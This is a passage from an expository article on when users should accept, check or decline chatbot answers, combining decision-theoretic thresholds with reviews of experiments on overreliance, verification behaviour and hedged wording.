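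They prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when you can expect it to do better than you would. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure should follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. This rule covers a choice between two answers, but the patient with the headache also needs to know when an answer is good enough to act on at all.

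### When to accept an answer

Say that accepting a right answer gains the user *G*, accepting a wrong one loses her *L*, and declining leaves her where she was. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, accepting it is worth on average

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This is above zero when

*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 90%. Accepting an answer with a 95% chance of being right gains her an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 points, so she should accept it. Over 100 such answers, she gains 95 points and loses 45 on average. About five of the answers are wrong, but accepting them was still the better choice at the time.

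For the patient, *G* is a night without a headache and *L* is the average loss from acting on a wrong reply. In the earlier example, a wrong reply led to a bleed in 2 of 100 cases and did no harm in the other 98. An average loss of 9 means she considers a bleed about 500 times as bad as the relief is good.

The rule works only if *p* is the probability that her evidence supports. If the reply's confident tone makes her 95% sure when the evidence supports 80%, she will accept it and lose a point on average.

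Doctors have a similar rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer first described it in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + *B* ÷ *H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This equals *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*) when *B* is *G* and *H* is *L*. Their model also allows patients to give harms and benefits different weights. If the patient with the headache minded harm twice as much, *L* would be 18 and the threshold 94.7%, so a 95% chance would only just be enough.

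### When checking is worth the cost

If a check costs *c* and catches every error, a user who checks still gains *G* when the answer is right and avoids losing *L* when it is wrong. Checking is then worth *p* × *G* − *c*. Compared with simply accepting the answer, it pays if

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *L*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *L* = 9, the limit is 0.45, a little under half the value of a right answer. A short call to a night helpline might be a smaller burden on the patient than that, while an hour's taxi ride to a hospital pharmacy would probably be a larger one. She may therefore be right not to check an answer even when she can.

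If she would otherwise decline the answer, a check is worth up to *p* × *G*. If checking is equivalent to a loss of 0.2, she should therefore check any answer with a chance of being right between 20% and about 98%. She should decline answers below that range and accept answers above it, in both cases without checking. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for language models. Its systems use a low-resource, unreliable check to decide whether to accept an answer, reject it or check it thoroughly, and the best policies have two thresholds. In experiments on mathematical reasoning and sequential decisions, these policies were about as reliable as checking everything thoroughly and used far fewer resources. Pauker and Kassirer also added two thresholds for imperfect medical tests, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making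 for TB* explains.

Real checks miss some errors and reject some right answers. If a check catches 80% of errors but also makes the user reject 5% of right answers, its value at *p* = 0.95 falls from 0.45 to 0.05 × 0.8 × 9 − 0.95 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.31. A second, independent check of the same kind would add only 0.03, because most of the additional answers it led the user to reject would be right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives a general version of this trade-off for users who question a model about the details of its claim. Each further check lowers the maximum probability of accepting a wrong claim, but it also lowers the guaranteed minimum probability of accepting a right one.

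An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let a user verify the answer, because it may be correlated with the right answer without proving it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes this argument against Fok and Weld, who hold that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's explanations have a feature users can recognise, and the answer is right in 99% of these cases and 79% of the others. A user who accepts only answers with the feature averages 0.72 points per question, compared with 0.50 if she accepts every answer. If the answer were right 97% of the time with the feature and 93% without it, the feature would not help her, because she would accept the answer either way.

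People seem to consider how much effort checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers in easy mazes, but they reduced it in harder ones, where they saved more work. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or a right answer paid more. This shows that people adjust in the right direction, but not that they check as much as they should. The task was also one that anyone could check, unlike a claim about blood thinners.

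A poor decision about checking can go unnoticed when the result is good. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) had language models decide whether to pay for a test of a partner before relying on it. Testing was the best choice in 42 scenarios and skipping the test was best in 32. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid for a test that raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. One of the six, Gemini, then saw the partner succeed and made the best choices after that, so the mistake could not be detected from its later decisions.

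### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use an ideal user to work out why real users fall short. They assume that the user has an answer of her own, sees the AI's answer and chooses between them. Their framework has five quantities:

- The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the user follows the AI.
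- The *rational baseline* (R₀) is the score from always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is higher.
- The *rational benchmark* (R) is the average score of an ideal user who knows how likely each answer is to be right, given everything she can see, and always picks the better bet.
- The *mis-reliant rational benchmark* (Rₘ) is the best average score possible for someone with the real user's reliance level.
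- *Behavioural performance* (B) is the real user's average score.

A user over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal user's, and under-relies if it is lower. Guo and colleagues divide her shortfall into two parts and express each as a share of what an ideal user would gain over the baseline:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀).

Suppose a pharmacy student and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The chatbot is right on 54 of the 60 questions about common medicines and 16 of the 40 about rare ones. The student knows whether each question is about a common or a rare medicine, but has no other clue to who is right.

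| Policy | Follows chatbot on common medicines | Follows chatbot on rare medicines | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 30 |
| Always follow the chatbot (R₀) | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 70 |
| Ideal student (R) | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 78 |
| Best with 80 answers followed (Rₘ) | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 74 |
| Observed student (B) | 56 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 70 |

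The ideal student scores eight points more than someone who always follows the chatbot. The observed student gets none of this gain. She loses at least 78 − 74 = 4 points by following the chatbot 80 times when 60 would be best, so her reliance loss is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. She loses another 74 − 70 = 4 points by following it on some of the wrong questions, so her discrimination loss is also 0.5.

She has some ability to tell the questions apart. If she had chosen at random which 80 answers to follow, she would have scored only 62, and her discrimination loss would have been 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. The losses can exceed 1 because a user can do worse than the baseline.

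Even the ideal student accepts 6 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones, so a researcher who expected zero errors would count 22 mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that some studies compare the joint result only with what people achieve alone. By that comparison, the observed student would look very successful because she went from 30 right answers to 70, but she could also have got 70 by always agreeing with the chatbot.

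### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments, in which the AI made predictions or chose among fixed options. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that, whatever kind of assistance they had, they would have done better by always following it. An ideal user would have done only slightly better than that, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI together do better than the AI alone. Telling people how accurate the AI was led to about the same reliance loss as highlighting words in the review, but a smaller discrimination loss.

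In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI of about equal ability. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations had not helped because they led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often but find that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

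In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The original analysis found no clear difference between people who made their own prediction first and people who saw the AI's prediction from the start. By Guo and colleagues' measures, those who predicted first had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss.

The ideal user in these reanalyses may have had too much information. In their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the outcomes observed in each experiment as the true probabilities. If every case is unique, an ideal user with this information knows how each one turns out. They also repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped, which avoids much of this problem, and reached the same conclusions.

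### Users with no view of their own

The patient has no answer of her own, so she and the chatbot never disagree and her reliance level is undefined. We can still compare her with an ideal user if we treat what she would do without the chatbot, which is to put up with the headache, as her own answer.

Suppose the ideal user receives 100 replies, each with a 95% chance of being right, and she cannot tell which are right. If accepting a right answer gains *G* = 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses *L* = 9, accepting them all earns 50 points on average, while declining them all earns nothing. She therefore accepts every reply, and her wrong-acceptance rate is 100% even though she has made no error of judgement. If the chatbot were right only 80% of the time, accepting every reply would lose 100 points on average, so she would decline them all.

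In this situation the ideal user does no better than someone with a blanket policy, so R − R₀ is zero and Guo and colleagues' formulas would require dividing by zero. A researcher can report the lost points instead. A user who declined 20 of the 95% replies at random would lose 10 points.

Accepting nearly every answer can be the best policy even for people who can slightly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how people with the same ability as those who read reasoning traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment would score on 1,000 answers, 950 of them right, with *G* = 1 and *L* = 9. The criterion in the last row is the best one for people with a d′ of 0.57, according to signal detection theory.

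| Policy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as those participants did | 75% | 54% | 470 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 500 |
| Use the best criterion | 94% | 84% | 517 |

The best policy accepts 84% of the wrong answers. Judging answers as the participants did is better than accepting all of them only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about ten times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. Half of the answers those participants saw were wrong, so this doesn't mean that they were too strict.

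A user can also accept every reply because she trusts them too much, and this mistake may make no difference until more is at stake. If *L* is 49, the threshold for accepting a reply is 98%. Someone who is 99% sure of replies that are right 95% of the time will keep accepting them and lose an average of 1.5 points on each.

A researcher must know what information a user had before calling the user's decision an error. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can reveal poor decisions only if participants have enough information, in principle, to work out the best one. This information includes how the researchers will score their decisions and how the advice relates to the truth.

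Few experiments have met this requirement. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI help, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one experimental condition. Without that information, a study can still show that people were right more often with an AI than without it, but not that they made poor use of what they knew. Only seven of the 39 used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers.

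### Objections to the ideal user

Outside an experiment, people seldom know the probabilities that an ideal user relies on. A patient can't tell from a record of 18 right answers out of 20, like the earlier one for blood thinners, whether the chatbot is above a threshold of 90%. She can still act on her best estimate. At 90%, accepting and declining are equally good, and a reliable check is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, more than at any other probability. In an experiment, researchers can solve the problem by telling participants how accurate the answers are or showing them a sample of marked ones. Hullman and colleagues don't expect people to reason perfectly and use the ideal only as a fixed point for comparison.

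An average loss can also leave out rare disasters. Suppose the patient had forgotten that one bleed in 100 is fatal, and that she considers dying 100,000 times as bad as the relief is good. Including this adds 0.02 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 20 to her average loss, which becomes 29. Her threshold rises from 90% to about 97%, so a reply with a 95% chance of being right is no longer good enough. The formula can deal with rare disasters if someone includes them, but few scoring rules include them. Guo and colleagues' analysis of the law-school questions, for example, counts every wrong answer the same. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed tests for language models don't distinguish between small and large errors either. They write that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but that the harm depends on the problem, the use and the users.

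Some people also reject weighing a small chance of death against a night's relief. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the original model's treatment thresholds often look implausibly different from those doctors use, and that other researchers have built versions that allow for regret. Hullman and colleagues accept that there are alternatives to maximising the expected score, but they want researchers who choose one to justify it just as rigorously.

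The ideal user also maximises her score on the current questions, which ignores the value of keeping her own skills. A pharmacy student who always follows a good chatbot may score well today and never learn to notice when it is wrong. The calculation can include this value. If working out an answer herself leaves her 0.3 points worse off than accepting the chatbot's, but raises her score by 0.01 on each of her next 100 questions, she gains 1 point later and should work it out herself. Checking can have a similar long-term benefit, and *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* describes cases in which skipping a test saves money at first but prevents learning that would improve later decisions. The numbers are hard to find, because an hour-long experiment can't measure what a student will still be able to do after a year of accepting answers.

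## How often people accept wrong answers, and how often they check

Several recent experiments have measured what people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. Their results are hard to compare because some participants could have found the mistake with a minute's thought, others could have found it by watching a short video or searching the web, and others had almost no way to find it.

### Puzzles that people could have checked

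Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, people might be told that a shirt and a tie cost €110 together and that the shirt costs €100 more than the tie, then asked what the tie costs. Many people first think €10, but then the shirt would cost €110 and the two together €120. The correct answer, €5, takes some thought to find, but anyone who can add can check it.

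In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and another 238 could ask ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants with access to ChatGPT consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

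These rates give a signal-detection d′ of about 0.6, close to the value for people who read reasoning traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment. But the puzzle-solvers were much more willing to accept answers, with a criterion of about −1.1, compared with −0.4 for the trace readers.

The 79.8% overstates how often ChatGPT caused mistakes, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. People without ChatGPT solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. If those who consulted it would have done equally well alone, they would have solved about 46 of every 100 puzzles on which it gave them a wrong answer. They solved at most 20, since they followed the wrong answer on the other 80. ChatGPT therefore reduced their right answers by about 26, and most of the others who followed it would have been wrong anyway. The true reduction may be somewhat smaller, because people who scored worse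 on a reasoning test were more likely to follow wrong answers and may have solved fewer puzzles alone.

ChatGPT also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Average confidence was 77% among those who could use it and 65% among those who couldn't. Over all the puzzles, the first group answered about 51% correctly and the second 46%. Both groups were overconfident, and access to ChatGPT widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by about six points.

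The third experiment, with 450 people, gives some evidence on whether they accepted the wrong answers because they couldn't find the mistakes or because they didn't try. About half earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Everyone also had one puzzle to solve without ChatGPT.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
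|---|---|---|
| Solved the puzzle without ChatGPT | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Followed right answers, when they asked | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong answers, when they asked | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Solved the puzzle when ChatGPT was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Participants who received payment and feedback solved many more puzzles on their own, so the others could probably have done better with more effort. They also rejected more than twice as many wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. If feedback had only taught them to distrust ChatGPT, they would have rejected more of both. Their d′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the other group, which suggests they were working out or checking more of the answers. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, and the feedback may also have taught people that the puzzles were tricky.

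Unwillingness was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it. Even with payment and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they asked for. When ChatGPT was set to give wrong answers, the share of puzzles they solved was about 19 percentage points lower than when they worked without it.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed 67.4% of the right answers they asked for and 72.3% of the wrong ones, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart. Participants without a time limit followed 80.3% of the right answers and 74.6% of the wrong ones. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that people need time as well as motivation to check.

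The first experiment included no payment or feedback, so participants lost nothing by being wrong, and most people have good reason to expect ChatGPT to solve a short puzzle. Some participants who followed a wrong answer may have placed deserved trust in ChatGPT and seen no reason to make the effort to check. Shaw and Nave call this pattern of adopting answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", but they accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

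### Film details that hardly anyone could check

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, on questions that people can't answer by thinking harder. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Someone who had seen the film might remember, but most people would have to find the right scene. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. Each participant was asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

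In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance. This time, people without the model declined 44% of the questions, and people with access to the prepared answers declined 3%.

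The later experiments also varied whether participants had money at stake. Those who did gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the third of the experiments shown here, the model's answer appeared automatically, much as a search engine may show an AI summary above its results.

| | Declined, without → with model | Right, without → with model |
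|---|---|---|
| 812 people, no money at stake | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Same experiment, money at stake | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 843 people, no money at stake | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Same experiment, money at stake and a reminder before each question | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 853 people, automatic answers, no money at stake | 35% → 1% | Not given → 7% |
| Same experiment, money at stake | 39% → 7% | Not given → 14% |

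Payment made people somewhat more careful. When they could choose whether to consult the model, they did so on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions if money was at stake, and on 5.3 to 5.4 if it was not. They also gave more right answers when money was at stake, probably because they relied on their own memories more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the model would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

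Using the model could still lose people money, while anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. If the percentages in the fourth row refer to all six questions, people without the model got 27% right and 32% wrong and lost an average of about 3 cents in total, while people with the model got 16% right and 76% wrong and lost about 36 cents.

The 812 participants in the experiment also rated their confidence. Without the model or any money at stake, their confidence averaged 30% and they were right 28% of the time, so on average they judged their knowledge well. With the model, their confidence averaged 76%, but they were right 10% of the time.

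These ratings help explain why so few people declined. When a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People who had the model and money at stake were 74% sure on average, so by their own estimates they were right to answer. Those without the model were only 38% sure on average but declined just 21% of the questions, so many of them probably answered when they should have declined.

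Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. But people with an unchanged threshold would also decline to answer less often if they believed the model. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing whether people with the model are still more likely to answer than equally confident people without it.

The choice of questions also limits the conclusions. It does rule out the possibility that people did better by using the model, and the study shows that people can accept a wrong answer when they would otherwise have sensibly declined to answer or remembered the correct one. Marcoccia and colleagues further argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain why people declined to answer less often. But the participants did not know that the researchers had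 picked questions the model would fail, and someone who had found chatbots reliable on films might have had good evidence for trusting this one.

The experiments also can't show how often people make mistakes when using chatbots in general, or whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones, since the model gave hardly any right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so people might have scored higher with those models than without help.

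### Medical questions

Patients can rarely check a medical answer by reasoning alone, and usually have to trust whatever other source they consult. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in which people answered medical questions and could look things up. People with access to a language model checked other sources significantly less often than those without it, and gave fewer correct answers. Searching the web made people less likely to agree blindly with the model and improved their accuracy, but those with the model still did worse overall.

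The model seems to have replaced searches that people would otherwise have made. Similarly, the patient with the headache might have struggled through the leaflet in the packet, but may not open it if a chatbot gives her a clear reply. However, this finding relies on participants' own reports of whether they had looked anything up, which Yazan and colleagues consider unreliable.

People can search less without getting worse answers. Yazan and colleagues also mention a study by Kaiser and colleagues in which people used either ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and did no worse. If a medical chatbot gave better answers than patients could find themselves, patients could check less and still be right more often, though they would still be exposed to its errors.

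### When the source is a click away

A newer experiment recorded whether people looked at an available source. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, had 917 people answer three rounds of three questions about short YouTube videos on subjects such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant, based on Gemini 3 Flash, that had access to the videos. For some participants, the assistant switched without warning to plausible wrong answers in the last round.

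The longest videos lasted five minutes, so almost anyone could have checked an answer, but many people didn't. In the round with wrong answers, participants answered without watching the relevant part of the video for 45% of questions about videos under a minute and 60% of questions about longer videos. About 20% of these answers were right. When people watched the relevant part of a longer video, about 81% of their answers were right even though the assistant was wrong, compared with 86% for people who watched it and had no assistant.

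Participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways. But the researchers randomly assigned wrong answers to some participants, so those answers did cause a large loss of accuracy. Participants' confidence barely reflected this loss. It averaged about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition and was only slightly lower when people had not watched.

The results with the helpful assistant show why people might skip the video. On longer videos, people who had that assistant and did not watch the relevant part were right about 85% of the time, almost as often as people who watched without an assistant. The assistant also made people about 25% faster. By the last round, participants had seen it answer in two earlier rounds, and anyone who had checked its answers against the videos had found them reliable. Those who had checked may have had good evidence for trusting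 it, and they had no reason to reconsider when it suddenly changed. People who never checked behaved the same way with less evidence.

### Who checks, and what they check

Yazan and colleagues showed 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three answers were right and three were wrong, and the order was random. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

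Depending on the question, 36% to 38% of participants opened no other page before answering. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website (not a chatbot or an AI summary) for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Liao and Sundar offered people a button that checked a health claim, and half used it.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary websites to check an answer. Participants were more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, but whether the answer was right made no detectable difference. They therefore did not target wrong answers detectably better than if they had chosen which answers to check at random.

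Participants still showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by the time they chose. In a statistical model that controlled for other factors, the odds that a participant would agree with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right. More trusting participants, and those who thought the question was easy for the chatbot, were more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong.

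People who said they were familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and no less likely to accept its answer when it was right. They did not check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

Opening more websites did not make people more accurate. This result partly reflects the choice of questions, because the researchers picked ones on which sources conflict. One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. The answer key gives Colombia, but a Wikipedia page that participants could easily find ranks Venezuela higher. Another was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The key gives 2009, but one could make a case for 2000. A user who checked carefully could easily reach a wrong answer, or one that the researchers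 merely counted as wrong. Searching would probably help more with questions that have an undisputed answer, such as when a bus leaves.

Searching can also strengthen false beliefs. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news articles became 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. A search may turn up pages that merely repeat the claim, as the followers in Goldman's example repeat what their guru says.

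People who consulted other AI tools more often were right more often, and Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting them as a way to check answers. But participants did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than they usually did. The advantage may therefore come more from the kind of person who consults several tools than from the tools' answers.

Half of the participants saw a warmer version of the chatbot, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". Their odds of agreeing with its wrong answers were about twice as high as those of the other participants. The estimated effect for right answers was almost the same size but narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers single out the effect for wrong answers, which was significant. Warmth may have made people more willing to accept any answer, and it did not detectably reduce their accuracy.

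These figures may underestimate how many people never check. Most people who began the survey gave up when they learned that they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. These people may not have been paying attention, but some may have been users who accept every answer a chatbot gives.

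### What people say about checking

Surveys are an easier way to learn how often people check, but people may not describe their habits accurately. Yazan and colleagues asked their 199 participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. 33 wrote that they always checked, 115 said it depended, and 51 didn't mention checking.

The browser records look different from what people reported. The number of people who opened an ordinary website for every question was more than twice the number who said they checked everything. Only 54 people opened one for some questions but not others, so at least 61 of the 115 who said it depended opened one either every time or never. They may still have described themselves accurately, because some may have asked another chatbot or varied how carefully they read.

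Many participants said they checked when an answer sounded wrong. But there is no evidence in the records that they checked wrong answers more often than right ones, as they would have if this feeling had been a good guide. A survey can therefore show which signs people believe they use, but not whether those signs help them find errors.

Researchers who survey people about checking also need to ask what they count as a check. In the experiment, participants with high trust in chatbots were more likely to send the chatbot further messages and less likely to look elsewhere. They might honestly report that they had checked an answer when they had only asked the same chatbot again.

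### What people do before they accept an answer

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* examined how 77 people worked with answers from a chatbot based on GPT-4, recording their clicks, scrolling, typing and copying as they completed tasks. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make specific errors and to defend them if anyone objected.

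Participants did three tasks, each with a different way to check the chatbot's answers. In one, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, and could rely on common sense. In another, they summarised a scientific article, and could check the chatbot's summary, which contained 11 small changes of fact, against the article itself. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, and could search the web to find 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices. They had 15 minutes for each task.

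In the trip task, people who kept many errors typically copied text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and pasted it unchanged, while those who kept few copied one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. In the two writing tasks, some of those who kept few errors also read the task page before using the chatbot. In the ranking task, people whose scores fell most with the chatbot's help went back to it for item after item, while others read its answer once and did the ranking themselves.

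Nine people hesitated but were still misled. After a long pause, they questioned the chatbot, for example by pointing out that there is no air on the moon. It defended its answer, as instructed, and they accepted it. One participant wrote that after they discussed their disagreement, "it convinced me". Questioning the chatbot had felt like a check, but it gave these people no information from any other source. This was a small group, and a model that had made an ordinary mistake might have corrected itself.

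The link between copying and errors is partly a result of how the researchers measured reliance. In the two writing tasks, they counted how many of the planted errors appeared in a participant's final text, which measures copying as well as belief. A participant who pasted the whole answer would have kept every error, but one who believed them all might have repeated only a few in a short summary in her own words. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that they might earn less if they did not take the tasks seriously.

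Copying an answer suggests, at most, that the user didn't check it. A user who trusts a chatbot for good reasons would also paste its answer unchanged, and the software recorded mouse movements but not what people had noticed or already knew. The study had 77 participants, and some patterns were based on fewer than ten, so researchers can't yet use the records to tell which users are making a mistake.

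The table sorts the experiments by how easily participants could have checked.

| Could participants check? | Study | What happened with wrong answers | What people did to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, by thinking | Shaw and Nave | They followed 79.8% of those they asked for, or 57.7% with payment and feedback in a later experiment | Not recorded directly |
| Yes, by watching a short video | Møller and colleagues | About 20% of answers were right if people had not watched the relevant part | They answered 45% to 60% of questions without watching that part |
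| Yes, by common sense, reading or searching, depending on the task | *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* | People who copied more kept more errors when planning a trip | Some read the task first or edited the text, and a few questioned the chatbot |
| Partly, from sources that conflicted | Yazan and colleagues | The odds of agreement were about a third of those for right answers | 36% to 38% opened no other page, depending on the question |
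| Partly, from other medical sources | Kim, Liao and colleagues, as described by Yazan and colleagues | People with the model were right less often than people without it | They looked things up less often than people without the model |
| Hardly, unless they remembered the film | Marcoccia and colleagues | Without payment, 7% to 11% of answers were right, and people rarely declined | Not recorded |

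## What helps users tell right answers from wrong ones

Many people in these experiments accepted wrong answers that they could have checked. Developers can't force users to check, but they can change how an answer is presented, for instance by hedging it, marking doubtful figures or adding sources. Such a change helps users tell right answers from wrong ones if it widens the gap between the rate at which they accept right answers and the rate at which they accept wrong ones. If both rates fall equally, users have only become more suspicious.

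A change that passes this test can still do more harm than good if the chatbot is usually right. Suppose a warning lowers users' acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points and of right answers by 10, and that accepting a right answer gains 1 point while accepting a wrong one loses 9. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, then over 100 answers the warning prevents 0.05 × 15 × 9 = 6.75 points of losses but also 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points of gains. If the chatbot is right half the time, the warning prevents 67.5 points of losses and 5 points of gains.

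The test can also be too generous when people start out accepting almost everything. A user who becomes stricter while her d′ stays at 0.57 might go from accepting 95% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones to accepting 75% and 54%. Her acceptance of wrong answers then falls by 32 points, and her acceptance of right answers by only 20. The tables below therefore include d′, calculated from the acceptance rates in each paper.

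### Hedged wording

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. This is the experiment from the previous section in which people with access to a model looked things up less often. Three of the four groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were right. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group saw no hedges, and the fourth saw no AI answers.

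People who saw no hedges agreed with the system 81% of the time and answered 64% of the questions correctly. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%, and both changes were statistically significant. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 78% and accuracy 68%, and neither differed significantly from the group without hedges. The two kinds of hedge also did not differ significantly from each other on these measures, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". People without any AI answers were right 74% of the time, slightly more often than the most accurate group that had them.

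An exploratory analysis separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Group and answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
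| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

In the first-person group, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8 points and of right answers by 3. In the impersonal group, it lowered them by 15 and 12. Both kinds of hedge pass the test, but d′ barely changed in the first-person group and fell in the impersonal group, so a hedge seems mainly to have made people stricter about accepting the answer it was attached to. The researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. It could help only by making people think again or look elsewhere. People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

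More promisingly, even when an answer had no hedge, the first-person group accepted fewer wrong answers than the group that never saw hedges, and no fewer right ones. Seeing a few hedges may have made them check everything more carefully. A hedge that matched the model's confidence should help more, as Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis suggests, because it would also be evidence about whether that particular answer is right. These percentages are estimates from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.

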